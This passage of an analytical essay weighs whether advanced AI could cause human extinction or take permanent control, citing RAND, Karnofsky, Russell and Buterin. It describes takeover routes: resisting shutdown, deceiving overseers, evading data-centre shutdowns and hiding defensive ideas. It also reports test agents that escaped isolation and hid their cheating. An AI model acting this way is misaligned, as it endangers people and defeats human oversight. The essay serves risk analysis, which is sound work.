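The analogy has other weaknesses. An unarmed person alone is no match for a lion. Humans became dominant over tens of thousands of years by cooperating and passing on knowledge, so the fair counterpart to humanity is a large population of AI systems with an industry behind it. People facing an AI would also have general intelligence of their own, which lions lacked. Yudkowsky replied that the whole range of human ability is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human, which leaves room for a comparable gap above us. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the idea with a made-up scale on which chimpanzees score 350, average humans 500 and Einstein 750. Such a scale can be extended upwards indefinitely, but it doesn't measure how much power each extra point would bring.

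Humans have a mixed record of reaching the last survivors of a species, which is the task that matters most here. People have wiped out many species, but mostly as a by-product of hunting them or clearing their habitat. Deliberate campaigns against rats, cockroaches and mosquitoes have killed enormous numbers, yet these species still thrive.

Smallpox is the best-known success, and its eradication fits the premise about survivors well. Mass vaccination alone left pockets where the virus persisted, so from the late 1960s health workers increasingly searched for the remaining outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. The last natural case occurred in 1977. But smallpox was in some ways an easy target, because it had no animal host, caused a visible rash and could not plan. The campaign against polio, which began in 1988 and also searches for outbreaks, has not yet eradicated the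 disease. Observing survivors and adapting to them can bring a population to zero, but it doesn't always work, even when people are trying to eliminate something with no intelligence.

### Why combining several means is not enough

It is tempting to think that a system with several weapons could cause extinction just by using all of them. Suppose that 8 billion people face three attacks in a row, and that each attack kills 99% of those still alive. The number of survivors is then:

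8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 8,000

Two more attacks of the same kind would leave fewer than one survivor on average. Five such attacks would therefore probably kill everyone, even though none could come close to doing so alone.

This calculation assumes that the chances of surviving each attack are independent, but what saves people from one catastrophe often saves them from another. Remoteness, for example, might save a farming community from both war and disease. If the same 1% of people survive all three attacks, 80 million remain, and a fourth or fifth attack that misses the same people kills nobody.

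The truth would probably lie somewhere between. Let N be the population at the start, s the share of people whom no attack can reach, and q the chance that anyone else survives each attack. After n attacks, the expected number of survivors is:

N × [s + (1 − s) × qⁿ]

The second term shrinks quickly with each attack, but the first stays constant. The table compares the two extremes with a case in which no attack can reach 0.1% of people. In all three cases, the first attack leaves 1% of humanity alive.

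| Number of attacks | Survival is random each time | 0.1% always out of reach | The same 1% always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| 2 | 800,000 | 8.6 million | 80 million |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8.0 million | 80 million |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 8.0 million | 80 million |

In the middle case, a small group is out of reach of every attack, which leaves a thousand times as many survivors after three attacks as in the random case. Those in the middle case would also be better placed to recover. If 8,000 random survivors were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have about 19,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Wales, and most would never find another person. People who survived because they lived in remote communities would still have their neighbours, tools and fields.

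If a first attack left 80 million people alive, an attacker that could target the survivors could kill them all with a second method able to kill only 1% of the original population. That method would need far less destructive power than the first attack but much better information, because it would have to reach exactly those people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this agency risk.

But the surviving 1% would be the hardest people to reach. They might be at sea, underground or scattered through mountains, and they might know they were being hunted. An attack that wrecked the world's power stations, satellites and networks could also leave the system unable to find them. It might instead wait until it could strike everywhere at once, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios, where hidden factories release nerve gas or tiny robots "simultaneously from every square meter of the globe". Nobody has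 built or tested such a weapon, which is partly why it has no known limits.

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) suggests means that are closer to existing technology. A superintelligence might disrupt the world economy, take over automated laboratories to make a pathogen, or provoke a nuclear war by sending false signals to early-warning systems. Each would cause harm through a familiar mechanism, so the limits described for pandemics and nuclear war would still protect some people unless the system went on to pursue the survivors.

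### Human attackers are agents too

The contrast between AI and the older hazards may be unfair because it compares an agent, the intelligent machine, with tools such as warheads. The proper comparison would be with a government or terrorist group that has warheads. Torres argues that a dangerous technology can cause an existential catastrophe only when an agent uses it, whether on purpose or by mistake. Someone has to launch a nuclear weapon, and someone has to make the pathogen for an engineered pandemic. A world whose inhabitants love war and have one technology that could destroy them is more likely to destroy itself than a world with many such technologies and peaceful, compassionate inhabitants.

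People can also switch, combine and invent means of causing damage. Governments invented the atomic bomb. Aum Shinrikyo switched from anthrax to nerve agent, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 12 people and sickened up to 5,000, according to Torres. Human attackers can also look for survivors. Torres therefore lists superintelligence as one of five types of dangerous agent, alongside rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and individuals with private grudges. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), finds dangerous AI no scarier than the dangerous governments that already exist. He is even slightly less worried by the idea of AI having a greater role in nuclear politics, because human error and passion have played such a large part in it.

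The usual reply is that human attackers want to live. Torres points out that an agent trying to cause extinction must accept its own death and want everyone else dead. Governments and political terrorists generally do neither, because they want to rule the world or change it. Aum Shinrikyo expected its own members to survive the coming war. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 did not try to kill everyone else. Torres found no notable group that met both conditions. Yudkowsky made the same point about villains in general in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), writing that they "require a world in which to achieve their goals".

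Human attackers also depend on other people. An army needs farmers, fuel suppliers and soldiers who obey orders, so a campaign to kill everyone would destroy its own support long before it finished. Even a highly intelligent AI system would escape this constraint only if machines could run the power stations, mines and chip factories without human help. Until then, it would have a practical reason to keep some people alive.

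Neither part of the reply applies to every human attacker. Torres is especially concerned about lone individuals, whom cheaper technology could make far more dangerous, and thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed a button that destroyed the world. Such people might want everyone dead, including themselves, and would need little help to release a pathogen. But a lone attacker could hardly search the planet for survivors, which would take something like the resources of a great power. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* similarly distinguishes superpowers, which already have dangerous technology, from groups that want to end the world but lack the means.

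Torres expects that far more people will be able to cause an existential catastrophe by mistake than will want one. But after a laboratory leak or a false alarm, no one is trying to reach the survivors, so accidents leave the ordinary limits on the pathogen or the weapons in place. Torres (2023) later takes up the researcher Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom" in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, which shifts attention from who might want a catastrophe to who would be most responsible if one happened. Focusing on responsibility may be the better guide to prevention, though most of those responsible would presumably want survivors to recover.

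The contrast is much weaker for existential catastrophes in which people survive. A government that wants to live and has no plan to do without other people could still impose a permanent dictatorship on the whole world, which Torres counts as an existential risk. If an AI took permanent control without killing anyone, the result might differ from a human dictatorship mainly in who ruled and for how long.

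### Would a machine have a reason to attack?

The premise about conflicting goals faces a different objection, that machines need not want to dominate anyone. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were social primates who gained status and offspring through cleverness. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so they can be intelligent without that instinct. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely solitary lives and the females don't seek dominance. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), similarly accused believers in an AI takeover of projecting an "alpha-male psychology"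 onto intelligence.

These critics are right that intelligence does not give a machine a goal, but the people they criticise agree. Yudkowsky began his chapter on AI with a long warning against imagining machines as humans, and the standard argument for conflict relies on instrumental convergence, which does not require machines to desire power.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the point with a coffee-fetching robot in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. His example is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions step by step to maximize its reward. The robot gets a reward only for delivering the coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

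Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and p is the chance that the human switches it off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, its reward is certain to be 1. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they might fight back or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun objected that no sensible engineer would leave out a safeguard. Both objections fit into Russell's example as extra terms. Let r be the chance that an attack goes wrong and costs the robot its coffee, and let c be a penalty that the designers attach to harming people. An attack is then worth 1 − r − c, and the robot does better by attacking only if:

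p > r + c

Suppose that p is 1%. If r, the chance that an attack fails, is 5%, the robot should leave the human alone even without a penalty. But a more capable robot might have an r close to zero, and then only a penalty of at least 0.01 keeps the human safe. So as systems become more capable, human safety depends more on whether designers set the penalty correctly.

LeCun thought they would. He said that once the robot had delivered the coffee it would have no more reason to protect itself, and that people could add new terms to its objective when problems appeared. The first point holds for a task with a clear end, but not for an open-ended one such as making as much money as possible. The second depends on people noticing the fault while they can still change the system. LeCun observed that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks and, later, time spent in its app. Russell replied that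 this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, since the designers did make the mistake, but they could correct it because the software had no way to stop them.

Zador also suggested that a very powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that people should want to avoid that outcome too. In that case humans would lose control without dying.

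A more recent philosophical paper, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, disputes the claim that a rational agent will try to keep its goals, on the grounds that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so does not fail to take a required means to any goal it still has. If this is right, a system might let people rewrite its objective, which would make conflict easier to prevent. But the criticism does not apply to Russell's robot, which still has the goal of delivering the coffee when someone reaches for the switch.

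AI agents can do harm without any evident drive to dominate. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had reached the internet from an isolated environment, coordinated with one another and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the tasks were impossible without cheating, and some agents cheated and tried to hide it. This is evidence against the idea that an AI system will stay within bounds unless someone gives it a desire for power. It doesn't show that such systems would try to kill people, or that they could overcome a determined defence.

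LeCun wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such", which is close to Soares's view that extinction is hard to cause without optimising for it. They disagree about whether a system could develop such an aim while pursuing another goal. Yoshua Bengio, who joined the exchange, thought the whole dispute depended on whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. He was not sure they could, though he thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success but that Russell would not.

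### Which premises carry the weight?

For extinction, the ability to find and reach survivors matters more than the ability to switch mechanisms. An agent with a single weapon might still cause extinction if it could keep redesigning the weapon for the people it had missed, for example by releasing one new pathogen after another. Without the ability to find and reach survivors, an agent could combine every known means of destruction and still leave 8 million people alive in the middle case of the table. The two abilities are related, however, because different survivors may require different methods.

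Like an AI, a hostile great power could adapt and hunt for survivors, but a government needs people and normally wants some of them to live. A misaligned AI that could maintain itself without human help might have no such reason to stop.

The evidence is weakest for the steps on which the argument most depends. Human history provides good evidence that general intelligence can invent new means, and Russell's example shows that, at least in a simple model, a harmless-sounding goal can give a machine a reason to harm people. But no one has observed an AI system that could sustain itself without people, and the nearest precedents for eliminating every member of a population are campaigns against viruses.

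## Could an AI kill everyone, and would it have to?

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to work out how an AI could kill every human. They found that this would be very hard but could not rule it out. Critics replied that an AI would not have to kill everyone to cause an existential catastrophe, because it could take permanent control of the world while most people were still alive. Humanity might then die out anyway, as a side effect of whatever the AI went on to build.

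### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that "No scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". One convincing scenario would have disproved it, but they suspected that humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have.

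They counted only the death of everyone as extinction, so a collapse of civilisation was not enough. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They examined three methods: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate on a large scale).

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes RAND's study at length, lists three ways the team thought AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a part in decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, through political messages or false technical data. Or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they expected some people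 to survive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

Their finding on pathogens was less reassuring. They thought someone could probably design a biological attack that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help spread it around the world. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to infect everyone and kill 99.99994% of them. Communities that isolated themselves would escape infection, so an AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction.

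Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team did not think carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make much more potent greenhouse gases that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere cool enough for people to live. They called this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute.

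A plot to overheat the Earth would be hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was making a banned ozone-destroying gas. They could tell because its concentration was falling more slowly than expected. The unreported emissions came to roughly 13,000 tonnes a year. Overheating the Earth would take a total of more than 10,000 times that annual amount, so an AI would have to conceal a very large industry or prevent people from acting once they noticed it.

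The geoengineering case is also relevant to the comparison with climate change, because an attacker could get around the limit on warming from carbon dioxide by choosing a different gas. The attacker could be an AI or a human government.

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
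- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover its plans in time;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

They argued that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. They also thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

The results are therefore less comforting than the hypothesis. The team confidently dismissed only nuclear war as a way to kill everyone, and noted that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. Even a population large enough to recover might die out later, because it would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

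### Why only three methods?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published a reply in June 2025, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that RAND never explains why an advanced AI would keep to these three fields. The Observatory was also unconvinced by RAND's method of judging what such a system could do, which required the team to predict the choices of something much more intelligent than themselves.

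This objection is sound but limited. The team chose hazards that people already worry about, so their sample leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Showing that three methods would probably fail is therefore only weak evidence that a different method would fail too.

But no one can examine a method that hasn't been described, and the Observatory's reply describes no new weapon. A reader who commented on the reply asked for a concrete strategy, since a single good example would have refuted RAND's hypothesis. RAND's four requirements also apply beyond its three cases. An AI with a new kind of weapon would still have to get it made, use it before people stopped it and keep running after they were dead. A critic who thinks RAND was too optimistic therefore has to show that an AI could meet those requirements or would not need to.

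### Taking control with far fewer deaths

The Observatory argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want, because they need only show enough strength to end resistance. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. At the same rate, about a million deaths would be enough to make the whole world surrender.

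The bombing was only part of the reason for the surrender. German troops had already been fighting in the country for four days, about 2,300 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Even including the soldiers, the figure is only about 0.04%.

A bigger problem is that no fixed share of deaths makes a country surrender. The Soviet Union lost roughly one in seven of its people in the same war and kept fighting. The decision to surrender also depends partly on what people expect to happen afterwards. Most Dutch people could expect to live through an occupation, but a population that expected extermination would have much less reason to give up, though an AI could lie about its plans.

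Germany's conquest of the Netherlands is also a poor model for an AI taking over the world. Germany defeated one small neighbour, while an AI would have to overcome or outwit every government, including nine with nuclear weapons. On the other hand, the Dutch government carried on from London and Allied armies eventually drove the Germans out, whereas a world controlled by an AI would have no outside force to rescue it. The example supports the claim that taking control can kill far fewer people than extinction would, but it is weak evidence that an AI could take control of the world.

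The events after the surrender also support the Observatory's claim that killing becomes easier for someone already in control. The occupiers murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, and detailed population records helped them find their victims. The isolated survivors RAND describes would be hard to reach during a pandemic, but an AI that governed the world could spend decades finding everyone, and it could prevent people from hiding in the first place.

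Another reader objected that the Observatory had changed the standard for judging RAND's study, which RAND had deliberately restricted to extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe, so the study addresses only part of the danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that the odds people give of "doom" from AI are ambiguous in the same way. Some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control.

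### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity through numbers alone, even if each was no more capable than a skilled person. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes that the systems would try to do this and would work together, and sets aside why they might want to.

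Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

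Round numbers show how such a figure can arise. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second to work at human speed. The same computing power could then provide:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 320 million years of work, or 320 million copies working for one year.

The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Many current systems work through many intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, there would be only 3.2 million of them. But Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to use it more efficiently.

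Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off the data centres, but he thinks the systems could find ways around this. They might recruit people to rent servers for them, or use a company's own servers while appearing to do the company's work. They could also wait. He expects companies to do most of the work of spreading AI through the economy, because it would be profitable, and to connect it to robots and perhaps weapons. He compares the systems to a rebel movement that holds off fighting until it has a real chance of winning.

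Karnofsky argues that competition between companies would offer little protection, even with no single AI dominant, if all their systems had goals at odds with ours and cooperated against us.

His calculation is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a godlike superintelligence could be dangerous. Its weakness is the assumption that so many systems would turn against people and coordinate without anyone finding out in time. Copies of one system would have the same training and might share the same wrong goal, so they could coordinate more easily than human rebels. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also coordinated, but they were working on tests set by the same company. There is much less evidence that systems from rival companies would cooperate.

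### Handing over control

An AI might not need force if people gradually gave it control. Moon, the RAND mathematician, later studied this possibility with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, who describes their work in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). They applied social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to groups that include AI systems.

Boudreaux describes three ways in which people could lose their say in a group's decisions. Machines might replace them, AI systems might in effect become voting members of the group, or an AI might control the agenda. The last would be the hardest to notice. Suppose a city council has to choose one of 100 sites for a new hospital, and an AI draws up a shortlist of three. The councillors vote freely among those three, but they may never learn why the AI rejected the other 97. If AI systems drew up the options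 for every decision, people could still vote on all of them and control very little.

The transfer of power to AI systems could become permanent because people might lose the skills to run things themselves, and removing AI from thousands of institutions would be costly and complicated. The AI systems would also have to agree to give the power back. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people overrule an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to make decisions and how many tasks AI systems take on. Governments don't have an agreed set of warning signs, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

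Almost none of RAND's requirements for extinction would apply to this kind of takeover. The AI systems would not need to want anyone dead, and they could depend on human workers indefinitely. But the process Boudreaux describes could stop at any point before it became irreversible, and people would have some chance to notice it at each step. A group could reverse the change more easily if it still had the skills to do without AI.

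### Extinction as a side effect

An AI that took control might make the Earth uninhabitable even if it never set out to kill anyone. AISafety.info argues this in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a response to forecasters in a tournament on existential risk who thought it would be extremely difficult to kill all but 5,000 people. Some pointed to remote communities, which an AI might leave alone because they posed no threat.

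AISafety.info answers that such an AI would run its own industrial civilisation, which could double in size much faster than the human economy. It might cover the land with data centres, factories and power plants, or take the planet apart for raw materials. People would then die from losing the conditions they need to live, as many species have died out when people cleared their habitats.

Waste heat shows how quickly growth could become dangerous. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), an average of about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. By comparison, a doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre. The table shows how much heat industry would add if its energy use kept doubling and came from a source such as nuclear fusion.

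| Doublings | Energy use | Heat per square metre | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubled every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 0.04 watts | now | now |
| 7 | 2,560 terawatts | 5 watts | 245 years | 7 years |
| 10 | 20,480 terawatts | 40 watts | 350 years | 10 years |

After seven doublings, waste heat would have slightly more effect than a doubling of carbon dioxide. After ten, it would have about ten times the effect, and the cold regions that might shelter people from ordinary climate change could become too hot. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but they would take up land that people need to grow food.

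Human industry would cause the same problem if it grew for long enough, though people would have a strong reason to stop before then. An AI would have to keep its machines from overheating, but it would not need crops, rain or breathable air.

The argument assumes that the AI has secure control of the world and no concern for people. AISafety.info grants that people might survive if the AI cared about them even slightly, perhaps as part of a deal. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so in the long run an AI that could collect the rest in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. But it would first have to build its space industry from the Earth, and during that period it would have the most to gain from using the land people live on. An AI with no concern for people would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss to spare them.

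AISafety.info's argument directly challenges RAND's conclusion that an AI could cause extinction only if it had that objective. RAND's scenarios begin in a world that people still run and can defend, where killing everyone would take a deliberate campaign, whereas AISafety.info's argument begins after an AI has taken over. If the argument is right, such an AI could cause extinction without having that objective, but it would need an economy that could grow without human workers.

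### An AI that still needs people

No current AI system could run such an economy. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used this fact to criticise Yudkowsky's picture of an AI conflict in which everyone on Earth falls dead within the same second. If that happened in something like today's society, the AI would probably doom itself too, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. The specialised chips that AI systems run on last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a global supply chain. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of experienced engineers, and other companies have found it difficult to copy.

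A very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts replies that it could not be sure until it had tried, and that killing everyone before then would risk its own future. Trying would also be risky, because people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice that it had the wrong goal. The AI could try to persuade or force the engineers to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of many people in many countries.

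All of this assumes the AI has long-term goals and so has a reason to survive. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might not care what happened to it, but such an AI would have less reason to seek power. It could still kill everyone even if that meant its own destruction, as humans sometimes commit murder-suicide.

A reader complained that AI Impacts had overlooked obvious partial solutions because it had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. A stockpile of chips is an example. If half of the chips failed every six years, one in sixteen would still work after 24 years, enough to run 20 million of the 320 million copies in the earlier example. This would give an AI time to learn how to make more chips, provided it could keep the electricity on.

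An AI might not have to prepare in secret either, because companies already have commercial reasons to automate factories, mines and power plants and might do much of the work openly. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) judges it plausible that someone could soon build a generally capable robot controlled by AGI, although many technical problems remain. It warns that a single software update might then put millions of robots under the control of a hostile state or a rogue AI. Two of its authors, Vermeer and Lathrop, also worked on the extinction study. As AI Impacts points out, robots with capable hands would not automatically have the skills of experienced chip engineers. But capable hands would remove one of the biggest obstacles to learning those skills.

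Experts disagree about when AI could do without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could keep multiplying if every human died. Cotra thinks such systems are almost imminent, while Lee thinks they may never exist.

As long as AI systems depend on people, people have some bargaining power and more time to discover a problem. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly argues that a rogue AI would first face many physical constraints, which would give researchers several opportunities to intervene. But this dependence does not prevent people from losing control. An AI that relied on human workers would have a reason to keep them working and stop them from switching it off. It might rule people for decades before it could replace them,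 and only then could it pursue, without endangering itself, the kind of industrial growth that would kill them.

### Would defenders have AI too?

Many of these scenarios assume that one AI or alliance of AIs becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay much the same. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputed this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a detailed fictional forecast of the development of superhuman AI. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends three months covering open land and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides that people are in the way and kills most of them with biological weapons, while drones hunt down the survivors.

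Buterin pointed out that the same story has AI curing cancer and ageing by 2029. A world with such advanced medicine should be able to defend itself against disease much better than ours can. He thinks that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne infections by a factor of 4, that immediate detection and quarantine might cut it by another factor of 3, and that a modest strengthening of the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give:

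4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He suggests an overall reduction of perhaps 10 to 20 times, which he says would stop even measles. That is true near the top of his range but not at the bottom. Measles has an R0 of 12 to 18, so an 18-fold reduction would bring it to 1 or less, and an outbreak could not grow. A 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would still infect about 31 to 73% of people according to the final-size equation. His claim also assumes that people everywhere adopt the measures and that no measure makes another less effective.

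Buterin calls an all-out biological war with AI extremely dangerous and admits that his defences against disease would not cover mirror bacteria or tiny killer drones. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a strong position from attacking. Like dependence on human workers, this risk of failure would make the AI less likely to try to kill everyone, but would give it no reason to surrender the power it already had.

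Buterin's defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not control local security forces everywhere, could not hack all the defences at once, and did not have so much influence over what people read and hear that nobody wanted to resist. He thinks people can meet all three conditions. He expects security software to favour defenders in the end, because programmers could use AI to find and repair faults before an attacker could exploit them. To resist manipulation, each person would have an AI loyal to them that could check information from other systems.

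Kokotajlo and others answered in the comments on his post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). His main objection was that in the darker ending nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The systems that design vaccines and check software for faults are misaligned or arrive too late to matter. The AI researcher Abram Demski added that if all the best systems belonged to the same coalition, they could fail to produce any defence that stood in their way, or make it badly. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences might agree to overthrow humanity and divide the gains, so rival systems would not help unless at least one was on our side.

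Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time even without sabotage. If defensive AI was supposed to stay ahead of harmful AI, he asked, why had nobody built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that conversations with AI had apparently encouraged?

Even so, Kokotajlo agreed that a rival with a friendly superintelligence could build the defences Buterin describes, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. But he feared that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Tom Davidson, another commenter, was less worried about a six-month lag, because he thought building the physical means for a takeover would take years. If Davidson is right, people would not need the most advanced AI to defend themselves, but they would still need a reasonably advanced one they could trust.

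Davidson also suggested a way to check whether an AI was holding back. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and have human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts thought of an important defence that the AI had left out, the developers would have reason to be suspicious and could train it to stop hiding ideas. Kokotajlo was doubtful, because he expected employees to disagree about whether an omission showed bad intentions or just a reasonable difference in priorities. The AI might also keep their trust by working enthusiastically on every defence except the ones that could stop it.

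## Does intelligence have limits of its own?

Davidson thinks an AI would need years to build the means for a takeover, because even a clever plan needs factories. Several critics argue more broadly that intelligence has limits of its own, so AGI has a domain constraint after all. They are right that no system can foresee everything, learn without evidence, act without machines or improve itself forever. But the comparison with the older hazards depends on whether these limits would stop a capable system or only slow it down.

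### Prediction

Some things are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. The weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in the first measurements keep growing. Let d be the time in which errors double, δ the error at the start and Δ the largest error that leaves a forecast useful. Then:

useful range of a forecast = d × log₂(Δ/δ)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ten doublings, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. In the real atmosphere the gains are smaller, because the smallest disturbances grow fastest, and meteorologists generally doubt that detailed forecasts can ever reach much beyond two weeks.

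The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a survey that found similarly poor returns in weather prediction, protein folding, oil-reservoir modelling, chess and Go, where performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Linear improvement was still enough for chess programs to surpass every human player.

Other problems are hard because there are too many possibilities to check. A courier with 20 stops can visit them in more than two quintillion different orders. If each extra stop doubles the work of finding the shortest route, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more stops in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every problem of this kind exactly. But a courier only needs a good route, and chess programs beat the best human players although nobody has worked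 out perfect play. A good cipher may resist any computer that anyone could build, but a thief can still trick an employee into giving up the key.

An agent can also make up for poor foresight by correcting its course as it goes, as a pilot does in gusty wind. This works less well for a plan that allows only one attempt. An AI that tried to strike everywhere at once would have to guess how millions of people would react, and a failed attempt would reveal its intentions.

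Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human performance in both fields is already close to the "irreducible error", the error that comes from chance.

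The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what irreducible error means. It is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time and that no available information shows which ones will. The best possible forecaster says 70% every time and scores:

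0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

A weaker forecaster who says 60% every time scores 0.22, where lower is better. Even a superintelligence could improve on that score by only 0.01 unless it found new information.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why humans should already have reached the minimum. It points out that in 1980, professional pundits would have looked like the limit of forecasting accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with better tools later beat individual superforecasters.

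Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a guide to AI as Normal Technology that this history supports their view. They define human ability as what people can do with their tools, including AI. Better data can lower the irreducible error for everyone. They think forecasting is unlike chess because a trained team can get nearly everything out of the available data without huge amounts of calculation.

Neither side has measured how much room for improvement is left. Experiments published in 2025 found language models more persuasive than people in online debates. This counts somewhat against the prediction about persuasion, though changing someone's opinion is easier than making them act against their own interests. Even if both predictions hold, they provide limited protection, because people have organised successful coups and conquests with only human foresight and persuasion.

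### Experiment

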